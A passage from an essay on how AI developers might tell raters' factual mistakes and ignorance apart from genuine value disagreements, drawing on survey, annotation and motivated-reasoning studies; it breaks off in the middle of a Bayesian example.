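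Hedging a claim makes it less likely to be wrong, but can also make it too imprecise to use. Suppose 50 rats receive a chemical and none develops a tumour. A true risk of 5.8% would produce that result one time in 20, so researchers might report 5.8% as an upper limit. If they want a limit that would produce the result only one time in 1,000, they have to raise it to 12.9%. They can publish both figures, but neither is much help to a regulator who worries about one cancer per million people. Hedging avoids the value judgment as long as the cautious claim is still precise enough to act on. Beyond that point, someone has to decide how much certainty to give up for a more useful claim, and that decision depends on how harmful an error would be.

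### Stating the value premises

When people disagree about what "well-being" should mean, it can help to turn the definition into an explicit condition, a remedy based on the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Probabilities and ranges don't help with this kind of disagreement. With the condition added, "Long commutes lower well-being" becomes "if well-being means satisfaction with one's life, long commutes lower it." Researchers can test the second sentence whether or not they like the definition.

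Alexandrova agrees that researchers should state their value premises, but denies that this is enough. Someone still has to choose a definition of well-being, because researchers can't test every one that people have proposed, including well-being as knowledge of God. Researchers also make other value choices throughout a study, such as which kinds of parental involvement count as healthy. She also argues that researchers learn about values by studying facts. For example, developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how growing up in institutions affects orphans. Leaving all the value questions to philosophers or voters could waste that knowledge.

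Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional form because it shows readers the definition behind a result, and the people who choose definitions can still consult researchers and use their knowledge. This works well for a single finding. But a government that wants to publish one measure of national well-being has to choose a definition, and so does a chat model when a user insists on a yes or no. Stating the chosen definition doesn't give people who reject it a reason to accept it.

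Alexandrova therefore adds two rules. Researchers should check whether the result holds under all the main definitions, and if it doesn't, experts and the people affected should choose a definition together. Britain's Office for National Statistics did something similar between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public to comment on its proposed measures of well-being. It then included as many of the competing items as was practical. Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. The check across definitions is cheaper and more useful to a developer. If a claim holds under every definition the raters accept, their different values are no reason to treat it as open.

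### How well people sort facts from opinions

A developer may not be able to replace this analysis by asking raters which statements are factual, because surveys suggest that many people would answer badly. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) describes a test in which 5,035 US adults classified statements as factual or opinion. They were told to call a statement factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if they thought it was inaccurate, and an opinion if it rested on values and beliefs, even if they agreed with it. Five statements were factual and true, five were opinions, and two were borderline, including the claim that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections".

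Most people sorted at least three of the five statements in each set correctly, but random guessing would achieve that half the time. Among people with high political awareness, 36% got all five factual statements right, compared with 17% of those with low awareness.

In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) analysed a 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans that repeated Pew's ten clear-cut statements and added two. A selection shows how the results varied.

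| Statement | Researchers' label | Correct in 2018 | Correct in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | factual | 77% | 70% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | factual | 54% | 54% |
| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | factual | not asked | 26% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the US economy | opinion | 73% | 69% |
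| Democracy is the greatest form of government | opinion | 69% | 58% |
| Diversity helps make America great | opinion | not asked | 48% |

On average, respondents classified 59.9% of the 12 statements correctly, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. The statement about the Earth's age is false, but it is still a factual statement because evidence can refute it. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people called it an opinion because they thought its supporters were wrong but entitled to their view. A rater who thinks this way would treat a plain error as a difference of perspective.

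Party loyalty affected how people sorted facts from opinions. In Pew's survey, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans recognised the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual, while 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called the opinion about the minimum wage a fact.

Mettler and Mondak gave each person two scores to separate this bias from other mistakes. Accuracy was the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by 12, or zero for anyone with six or fewer correct. Partisan error measured how far a person's answers favoured their own party by treating its claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. The averages were 26.9% for accuracy and 28.5% for partisan error, which left 44.6% for mistakes with no partisan direction. Guessing alone would give about 11% on each score, so both patterns are real but somewhat overstated. People with more education,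 cognitive ability or political knowledge made fewer non-partisan mistakes but differed little in partisan error. Hiring better-educated raters would therefore probably not remove partisan error.

Part of the partisan gap in how people classify statements as fact or opinion comes from insincere answers. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. They suspected that people call a statement an opinion partly to signal that they disagree with it, so they had some participants say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it. This shrank the gaps between political camps, and Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers had inflated them by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Accuracy didn't significantly improve, because some people had been giving the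 correct classification for partisan reasons. Asking raters about agreement first would therefore make their classifications more honest without making them more reliable.

The surveys also ask people to classify every statement as either fact or opinion, and some statements fit neither category. One of Pew's factual statements was that ISIS had lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. Mettler and Mondak now consider it borderline, because people can disagree about what is significant. The minimum-wage statement is also partly factual, since evidence bears on how a $15 minimum would affect jobs and prices. Someone who calls the whole statement factual is wrong about "essential for the health", but has noticed the factual part, which the label "opinion" leaves out.

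### Splitting one claim into its parts

Classifying the parts of a statement is more informative than classifying the whole. An example is the claim "this pesticide is safe enough to use near schools", applied to a hypothetical farmer who sprays it beside a school with 500 pupils. The measurements below are invented.

Air samples and wipe tests show that the average pupil takes in 0.00002 milligrams of the pesticide per kilogram of body weight per day, averaged over a lifetime. For the same children and the same period, average intake has one correct value. Choosing to study the average child rather than the child who plays beside the fence is partly a value judgment, so the report should give figures for both.

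**Estimated harm.** In a laboratory study, 5 of 50 rats given 1 milligram of the pesticide per kilogram daily developed tumours, and no rats did without it. If risk is proportional to dose, and children respond as rats do, the pupils' added lifetime risk is 10% × 0.00002, or two in a million. Across the whole school, the chance that at least one pupil will get cancer from the spray is about one in 1,000. The true risk has one correct value, even if nobody can determine it.

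**Uncertainty.** The pathologists also found three borderline growths. Counting them as tumours raises the rats' risk to 16% and the pupils' to 3.2 in a million. Reporting the harm with and without these growths shows readers a choice that a single estimate would hide. But the pesticide may do nothing below a certain dose, in which case the pupils' added risk could be zero. Douglas describes a long dispute of this kind over dioxin. A study with 50 rats per dose can't settle the question, because a dose that gave cancer to one rat in 100 would cause no tumours in about 60% of such studies. Some claims about the uncertainty are wrong, such as "the study proves the risk is zero", but informed people can differ over how much weight to give the straight line, even though only one account of the biology is true.

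**Acceptable risk.** Douglas reports that US regulators set the limit for chemicals that damage DNA at one extra cancer per million lifetimes. The question of what the legal limit is has one correct answer, but measurements can't determine whether parents should accept that limit for their children. Under a limit of one in a million, whether the average exposure is acceptable depends on the scientific dispute, because the estimate of zero is below the limit and the estimates of 2 and 3.2 are above it. Under a limit of ten in a million, the average exposure is acceptable on all three estimates, so people who accept that limit can reach a judgment before the dispute is resolved.

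Ranking policy options requires values as well as facts about their effects. Suppose spraying only at weekends would remove almost all the exposure at little cost. Someone who finds a risk of two in a million acceptable could still oppose spraying on school days, because the risk is so easy to avoid. If the pesticide killed mosquitoes that spread a dangerous disease, someone with a stricter limit on risk might still allow spraying.

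| Part of the claim | Can it have one correct answer? |
|---|---|
| Measured exposure | Yes, once the children and the period are fixed |
| Estimated harm | Yes, although current evidence may not reveal it |
| Uncertainty | Partly: evidence rules out some accounts, but experts may weigh the rest differently |
| Acceptable-risk threshold | No, although the current legal limit is a fact |
| Policy choice | Not from the facts alone |

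Three raters who reject the answer "yes, it is safe enough" may each object to a different part of it. One believes the pupils take in 100 times the measured amount, another will not accept any added cancer risk for children, and the third would accept the risk but would rather the spraying happened on weekends. Only the first rater's vote rests on a factual mistake, as did Ben's vote against the flood barrier, which he changed once he saw the tide records.

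## How can error and ignorance be told apart from a difference in values?

Splitting a claim into its parts shows where raters could disagree, but not where a particular rater does. The votes of the three raters who rejected "yes, it is safe enough" don't show which of them had the exposure wrong. To find out, a developer needs more information, such as a reason, a second judgment some weeks later, or a reaction to new evidence. Researchers have tried all of these, usually assuming that people give up mistakes more easily than values when they look again, hear an argument or learn a fact. That assumption holds often enough to be useful, though under every test some mistakes persist and some values change.

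### Asking raters to judge the reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four raters trained in computational linguistics to label 500 pairs of sentences. The raters decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and marked whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the raters who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

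The raters rejected 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, and 129 of the 878 different labels counted as errors as a result. Removing the labels that raters had taken back raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only reasons that at least two of the other three raters accepted, though part of that rise is automatic because the filter selects for agreement. The average pair still had 1.5 labels after the raters checked their own reasons and 1.28 after their peers checked them, so much of the variation was backed by reasons that raters accepted on review.

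The two checks, a rater's own later judgment and a vote of the other raters, can disagree about whether a label is an error. In one pair of sentences, the first says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". In the second round, the rater rejected that reason because a lowest price implies nothing about the highest, but two of the other three raters accepted it.

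Reading raters' reasons helped to find errors, but using skilled raters helped more. The researchers ranked the labels from most to least suspect in several ways and counted how many of the top 100 were errors that raters had admitted. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers found 35, ranking by the votes of the four trained raters found 42, and ranking by how many peers accepted the reasons found 47.

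Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that whether raters rejected their own labels depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the sentence. In their model, a typical rater rejects about 7% of their own labels. A rater one standard deviation more self-critical rejects about 21%, and a rater one standard deviation less self-critical rejects about 2%. Four raters are too few for precise figures, but the spread suggests that the test partly measures how willing people are to admit a mistake.

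Self-validation mainly catches slips. A rater who believes that antibiotics kill the germs that cause colds will still find that reason convincing a month later. Peers will object only if they know the belief is false. In a group of four where three share the belief, peer validation would lead to the false answer being approved and the true one rejected.

### Comparing the evidence that raters point to

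If raters disagree because one of them missed something, they should point to different evidence. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) checked this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Raters disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of these they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

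For each pair of raters on these posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. If one rater marks four words, the other marks three, and two of the words are the same, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The researchers conclude that careless reading is an unlikely explanation for the different labels. They think these raters saw the same content but disagreed about where offence becomes hatred.

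That is plausible for many of the posts, but the measure can't confirm it. Raters' highlights overlapped by 0.568 on average when they chose the same label and by 0.586 when they chose different labels, a difference that could easily be chance. Also, if one rater recognises a nickname as an ethnic slur and the other takes it for a personal insult, both will highlight it, even though their disagreement comes from ignorance. Muhumuza and colleagues say they can't distinguish different thresholds from noise with three raters per post and no information about the raters' backgrounds.

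This test fails on the antibiotics question. Raters on both sides would highlight the sentence that recommends antibiotics, and that overlap would make a medical error look like a difference in values.

### Asking raters why they disagreed

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three raters described what potentially toxic Reddit comments implied, including whom the implication was about and whether it was negative. For 47 English comments, they then reviewed their answers alongside the others', corrected their own slips and classified the differences that remained. They called a difference "orthogonal" if all the answers were correct. For example, a comment on an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and raters had picked different implications as the main one. A difference was "subjective" if the raters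 still preferred their own readings but accepted the others as valid, and "disjunct" if they couldn't explain it in any of these ways. A further label marked answers that differed only because an earlier answer did.

How often the raters disagreed, and why, depended on the question. When judging whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, they agreed from the start on 55% of the comments. Slips accounted for another 21%, and orthogonal or subjective differences for only a few per cent. When judging what the comment attributed to its subject, such as a quality or a behaviour, they agreed from the start on 38%, with 11% slips, 23% orthogonal differences and 15% subjective ones. A developer who classifies whole comments as "factual" or "subjective" would miss this variation between questions.

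The 47 comments were an easy sample, because the researchers included only those that the raters had already agreed had a toxic implication. The raters also settled some classifications by majority vote, which brings back the problem the sorting was meant to solve. The method also relies on people recognising their mistakes. Many Americans in the surveys by Mettler and Mondak called a false statement about the Earth's age an opinion, and raters who did the same would classify the antibiotics myth as "subjective".

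### Letting raters argue

Discussion gives mistaken raters a chance to hear what they missed. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowdworkers for the main experiment in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official guidelines that define the right answer.

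Workers first labelled the items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each, though some groups lost a member, leaving two workers who disagreed. The groups discussed each case by text in two rounds, under invented names. Each worker then chose a final label without seeing the others' final choices, and could also mark the case "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved if everyone in the group ended with the same label.

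Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Workers who only reread the sentences, or who learned that others disagreed but couldn't talk to them, did not detectably improve, although each of these groups had only about 25 people. *Cicero* (2018) reports a larger effect in a word-association game, where discussion over several turns raised workers' accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

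Whether a group reached agreement was a poor guide to whether the question had a correct answer. If discussion settled only factual disputes, groups should have agreed less often about sarcasm. But in a model that accounted for the workers' reasons for disagreeing, sarcasm cases were slightly more likely to end in agreement, though the difference could be chance. The workers' own diagnoses were better predictors, and a group in which everyone called the case subjective had about 88% lower odds of reaching agreement than a group in which nobody did. However, workers gave these diagnoses after the discussion, and failing to agree gives people an obvious reason to call a case subjective. Overlap between the passages opponents highlighted didn't help to predict agreement, which is another reason to doubt the HateXplain test.

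People can also agree because they give in. To test for this, Schaekermann and colleagues looked at groups that had started with two against one. About half ended with everyone on the majority's side, which the researchers take as evidence that their procedure discouraged groupthink. This evidence is weak because the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved. If the dissenter had joined the majority in 50% of cases, the group had stayed split in 45%, and the majority had joined the dissenter in 5%, the result would have been the same, even though the majority would have prevailed in ten of every eleven resolved cases. Workers also had a financial reason to agree, since the researchers had offered them 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct answer.

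The accuracy results are better evidence that discussion can do more than apply pressure. Workers who saw that they were outvoted felt some of the same pressure but didn't become more accurate, so the improvement probably came from the arguments. When there is no answer key, a developer can ask people who changed their labels what persuaded them. Some workers in the study wrote that others had pointed out details they had overlooked, which suggests they had corrected a mistake. A worker who says "it was two against one" gives no reason to think the new label is better.

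Another option is to replace the group with a language model. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025), each worker discussed sarcasm and relation cases with a model that acted as a Socratic partner and encouraged them to consider other labels. This removes majority pressure, but workers may still defer to the model.

A sincere discussion can also end with everyone agreeing on a wrong answer. When groups resolved a case, they were less likely to reach the correct label if workers said the case needed expertise. For example, people who don't know the difference between a virus and a bacterium can listen carefully to one another and still agree that antibiotics will treat a viral infection.

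### Separating unclear items from disagreement

Some raters disagree only because the item leaves out something they need to know. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measure this kind of doubt separately. Each rater marks the whole range of ratings they would accept on a scale, which here runs from 0 to 1. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement depends on how much of a rater's range the other person's range covers, compared with the coverage expected by chance, which equals the width of the other range. For two raters,

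disagreement = average of (width of the other's range − share of one's own range that it covers)

Suppose two people each mark a range for how toxic a comment is. If one marks 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, both are fairly sure but they conflict, so ambiguity is 0.1 and disagreement is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, they are unsure over the same range, so ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

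The workflow gives ambiguous items more context. When raters disagree strongly about an item, a new group discusses it and writes a guideline for later raters. In a test on 50 online comments, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth, and guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth. Each tenth contained only five comments, and items chosen for their extreme scores usually score less extremely the next time, even without any intervention. More context also doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. When the researchers added it to every comment, disagreement rose by 3.5%, perhaps because raters who learned what a remark was replying to became more certain of different verdicts.

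Guidelines can also create agreement without correcting anyone. The instructions to participants gave the example of comparing the sizes of circular objects that differ in thickness. One acceptable guideline was to compare only the circles, and another was to count whatever takes up more space as bigger. Either would end the dispute, but only by defining "bigger". Similarly, a rule about which insults count as toxic can make labels consistent without bringing the raters' values any closer together.

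*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an AI model's error comes from an unclear task by comparing the model with new human raters. Suppose people miss an established answer by one step on 20% of items and the model does so on 30%. The method attributes 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% of the model's near misses, or 12 percentage points, to the task, and the other 18 points to the model. This works only if someone already knows the correct answers. If people and models repeat the same myth, the method would also treat their shared error as a difficulty in the question.

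### Supplying the missing evidence

The most direct test for ignorance is to give raters the missing information and see who changes their answer, as Ben did after seeing the tide records. Resnick and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Searching for or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments and Reduces Partisan Bias*. Liberal and conservative crowdworkers judged whether 374 news-like articles were misleading. One group only read the articles, another searched for evidence and gave a link to the best they found, and a third reviewed links the searchers had collected.

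Both searching and reviewing links reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives, so missing information probably caused some of it. Searching brought the crowd's ratings closest to those of professional journalists. A panel of at least 16 searchers matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did. But journalists can be wrong, and calling an article "misleading" mixes fact and values, since people can know exactly what it left out and still disagree about whether the omission matters.

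In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched the web to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned low-quality pages. A developer who lets raters find their own evidence may therefore reinforce their errors. The developer can avoid this by choosing the evidence for them, but then needs an independent reason to trust that evidence.

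Raters who don't change their minds may be standing by a value, but they may also distrust the source or want the conclusion to be false. A change of mind can be ambiguous too. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI model asked people to spell out arguments for their position. On gun regulation related to mental health, this moderated extreme views more than reflective writing or help with grammar did. Because the participants were developing their own arguments, the shift doesn't show that they had been wrong about a fact. They may have realised that their first answer overstated what they valued.

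### Estimating what informed people would prefer

Political scientists have a way to estimate the effect of information without giving anyone any. They ask people for their opinion, test their knowledge and record traits such as age, income and religion. A simple version with one trait is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bK + cD + dKD

Here p is the probability that a person supports a policy, K is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else. The last term lets knowledge have a different effect in the two groups. After estimating a, b, c and d from the survey, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves D unchanged, and recalculates support.

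Suppose half the residents of the flood-barrier town live on the coast (D = 1), everyone scores 0.4 on average in a quiz about floods, and the estimates are a = −1, b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0.5. At that average score, the model predicts that 40% of inland residents and 57% of coastal residents support the barrier, or about 49% overall. With K = 1, it predicts 62% and 82%, or 72% overall. So if everyone knew as much as the best-informed residents, the model predicts that a clear majority would support the barrier, with support still higher on the coast than inland.

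Bartels (1996) used a method of this kind in *Uninformed Votes* to study six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed, on average, by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but presidents seeking re-election still did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters. Althaus (1998) applied the approach to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*.

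The main objection is that knowledge may be correlated with other traits that affect people's opinions. Suppose the residents who know most about floods are mostly homeowners, who want the barrier because it protects the value of their houses. If the survey didn't ask about ownership, researchers would mistake its effect for an effect of knowledge, and the 72% would partly reflect ownership. They can add ownership to the model, but they can't measure every difference between people who learn about a subject and people who don't. Some people learn about a subject because they already care about it, in which case their values led to their knowledge.

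Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to inform. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) told some survey respondents that the US crime rate had fallen, and those respondents were less likely than the others to want more spending on prisons. Because the two groups otherwise differed only by chance, the information caused that difference. But such an experiment tests only the fact it supplies, while the regression is meant to estimate the effect of being well informed in general.

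Like the surprisingly popular method, neither approach can show that one side is correct when the question is a matter of taste.

### When is a moral disagreement only superficial?

Philosophers have a similar sorting problem. Moral realists, who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers, need to explain why people disagree about them so much. Doris and Plakias (2008), in *How to Argue about Disagreement*, discuss four explanations that realists use to argue that a moral disagreement is superficial:

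1. The parties disagree about a relevant fact that isn't itself moral, such as whether a punishment deters crime.
2. At least one of them is partial, for instance because they stand to gain.
3. At least one of them is reasoning irrationally.
4. They start from different background theories, such as different religious doctrines.

A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among informed, impartial and rational people. Doris and Plakias argue that some disagreements probably are fundamental. One of their examples comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man publicly claimed to have slept with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Southern employers responded more sympathetically to this letter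 than northern employers did. There was no such difference when the applicant's crime was stealing a car.

All the employers had the same account of the fight, none had a personal stake in it, and neither group seemed less rational than the other. Doris and Plakias think the responses reflect different views about when an insult justifies violence. Sceptics about moral realism take such cases as evidence that some moral questions have no single correct answer.

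Realists can reply that the letters didn't rule out every factual difference. Southern employers may have believed that a man who ignores such an insult invites further attacks, or that this applicant was unlikely to kill again. Ruling out all such differences would require far more than a reply to a job application. A developer doesn't have to settle this debate before training a model, though. Even if realists are right that the question has a correct answer, a developer can justify an override only if they have good reason to think they know that answer.

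### Two questions under every test

Suppose ten raters split six to four on whether antibiotics cure a cold, and again on whether doctors should keep a dying woman on a ventilator. Her doctors expect the ventilator to give her about two more weeks, mostly unconscious, and she left no instructions. The studies suggest roughly what each test would show.

| Test | Antibiotics for a cold | Prolonging the woman's life |
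|---|---|---|
| Judging one's own reasons later | Most raters stand by their reasons | Most raters stand by their reasons |
| Comparing highlighted evidence | Both sides mark the same sentence | Both sides mark the same prognosis |
| Classifying the disagreement | "Error" only if the mistaken raters realise it | Mostly "subjective" |
| Discussion | Correct answer likely if someone can explain viruses | Agreement possible, perhaps through pressure |
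| Supplying evidence | Most of the six change sides | Only those with false medical beliefs change sides |
| Estimating informed preferences | Large shift against antibiotics | Uncertain shift, since knowledge may stand in for age or religion |
| Doris and Plakias's list | A factual mistake explains the split | Some disagreement may survive all four explanations |

The first two tests give the same result for both questions, so they can't distinguish a common myth from a conflict of values. Showing raters the evidence separates the questions best, because a rater who accepts it has no medical reason left to prefer the answer recommending antibiotics. The developer should write both answers in the same style before repeating the comparison, so that tone doesn't affect the result.

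The votes about the dying woman may include factual mistakes as well. Suppose two of the six raters who want to continue treatment believe that patients in her condition usually recover. Once they accept the prognosis, they change sides, and the vote becomes six to four for stopping. What she would have wanted is also a factual question, and several more raters could change their votes if her daughter remembers a conversation about it. Those who still want to continue may accept all of this and still believe that two more weeks of life are worth having, even without consciousness. If the developer then overrides them as mistaken, the model learns to treat the new majority's values as medical fact.

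## How can motivated reasoning be recognised?

Raters who reject good evidence may be using motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. A developer might reasonably give less weight to raters who reason this way, but would first have to identify them. That is hard because honest people who start with different beliefs can judge the same evidence just as lopsidedly.

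### Beliefs that show which side a person is on

Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning in which people fit their reading of the evidence to the position that prevails in their own group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain that an ordinary citizen's mistake about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to matter. But someone who takes the other side's view may lose the trust of friends and colleagues, and perhaps business too. Each person can therefore gain by agreeing with the group, even though everyone suffers when a whole society forms its beliefs this way.

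Kahan and colleagues think that few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans are not polarised over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example. The myth that antibiotics cure colds probably isn't a sign of loyalty either, so a developer who finds raters repeating it should suspect ignorance before motivated reasoning.

To test the theory, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 US adults to interpret the results of an invented study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with these numbers:

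| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without one (107 of 128), so the cities with a ban did better. Many people conclude that the ban made crime worse because they notice that 223 is by far the largest number. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct answer. Others saw the numbers as results for a skin cream, with the headings in one order or the other. Each participant saw only one version, and 59% answered incorrectly.

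Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the skin-cream versions, 75% of the most numerate tenth gave the right answer, and political outlook made no meaningful difference. In the handgun versions, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right, and people did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for people who had answered seven. They suggest that people accept the easy, wrong reading if they like it and do the harder calculation only if they don't. Numerate people are better at the harder calculation, so they end up more divided by politics.

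If that is right, hiring more numerate raters would make ratings on charged topics more partisan. But the 20-point difference between 25 and 45 points had a margin of error of 16 points, so the evidence for this part of the theory was never very precise.

### The attempts to repeat the experiment

An early replication attempt by Ballarini and Sloman failed to find the effect. A guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed whether their study was a convincing one. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, cite one independent successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and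 similar topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in any scenario.

Kahan and Peters had suggested that replications failed because they used small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They used the numbers from the original study and covered five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

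People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped them equally whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer suited them and the more numerate half only 2 points better, though the difference between the halves could be chance.

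The replication supports the claim that political identity affects how people read data, but undermines the claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased. A developer therefore has little reason to avoid numerate raters on political topics, and some reason to prefer them. But choosing numerate raters won't remove the bias, because on average numeracy raised accuracy by the same amount for welcome and unwelcome answers.

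### Paying people to be right

A partisan answer to a factual question may not reflect what the person believes. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, suspected that some people use such questions to cheer for their party. In nationally representative US surveys in 2004 and 2008, during George W. Bush's presidency, they asked about topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of petrol. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2 and another got no money but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was "really important". Time limits made it hard to look up answers.

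The researchers measured bias by subtracting the share of answers that were wrong in a way that hurt the respondent's party from the share that were wrong in a way that helped it. Across both surveys, payment reduced this figure from 11.5 to 6.1 points. The 2008 results show that a free request worked about as well as money:

| 2008 survey | Errors that helped own party | Correct | Errors that hurt own party | Bias (points) |
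|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The request removed about two-thirds of the bias but barely changed the share of correct answers. Most of the respondents it affected apparently switched from a flattering mistake to an unflattering one, so they can't all have known the right answer and hidden it. A developer who gives raters the same instruction should expect their errors to be less partisan, but not necessarily less frequent.

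Mentioning Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of both incentives, although that reduction could be due to chance. Without incentives, the respondents who knew most about politics were also the most biased, but this link disappeared when they had an incentive to be accurate.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers, and paid them for answering "don't know". Small payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and showed that people often recognise when they don't know the answer.

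A simple model shows why the second payment matters. Suppose a respondent thinks the answer that flatters their party has a 30% chance of being correct and the awkward one a 70% chance. With no payment, they will give the flattering answer if they enjoy cheering even slightly. If a correct answer earns $1, the awkward answer is worth 40 cents more on average, so they will cheer only if they value it at more than that. But someone who has no idea which of four answers is correct expects 25 cents from any of them, and so loses no money by cheering. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, they do better to admit they don't know, unless cheering is worth more than 5 cents to them.

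A gap that shrinks when money is at stake can have several explanations. Some respondents may have known the truth and given an insincere answer. Others may have had no idea and used a shortcut, such as "the other party is in power, so unemployment must be high", until payment gave them a reason to think harder. The timing of the offer can help distinguish these explanations. If people learn of the payment only after reading the evidence, it can change what they report but not how they read the evidence.

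Payment also encourages people to guess what the questioner will count as correct. Someone who distrusts official figures might report the government's unemployment rate to earn $2 but still believe the real rate is twice as high. The request for accuracy in the 2008 survey mentioned that the government collects economic statistics, which hinted at whose figures would count. The fall from 11.5 to 6.1 may therefore overstate how much Democrats and Republicans really agreed.

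When developers pay raters bonuses for matching an answer key, they reward raters for predicting the key, so the answers may not show what raters believe. Developers could ask raters separately what they believe and what they expect the key to contain. Raters who give the accepted answer only to the second question know what the experts think but don't believe it, so telling them again is unlikely to help.

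### The same pattern without a motive

Most experiments on political bias use one of two designs. In one, some participants see a study and others see the same study with its result reversed, as in Kahan's experiment. In the other, participants read the same information, endorsed either by their own party or by the other one. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that changing the result or the endorsement affects not only whether people want to believe the information, but also how well it fits what they already believed or how far they trust its source. Either of these could affect their judgment even if they had no motive to reach a particular conclusion.

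Suppose Gina thinks there is an 80% chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and Hugo thinks there is a 20% chance. Neither cares which is true. Both believe that 70% of studies are sound and report the truth, while the other 30% are worthless and report either result with equal probability. A new study then reports that bans reduce crime. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives,

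P(study is sound, given its result) = 0.7 × prior / (0.7 × prior + 0.3 × 0.5)

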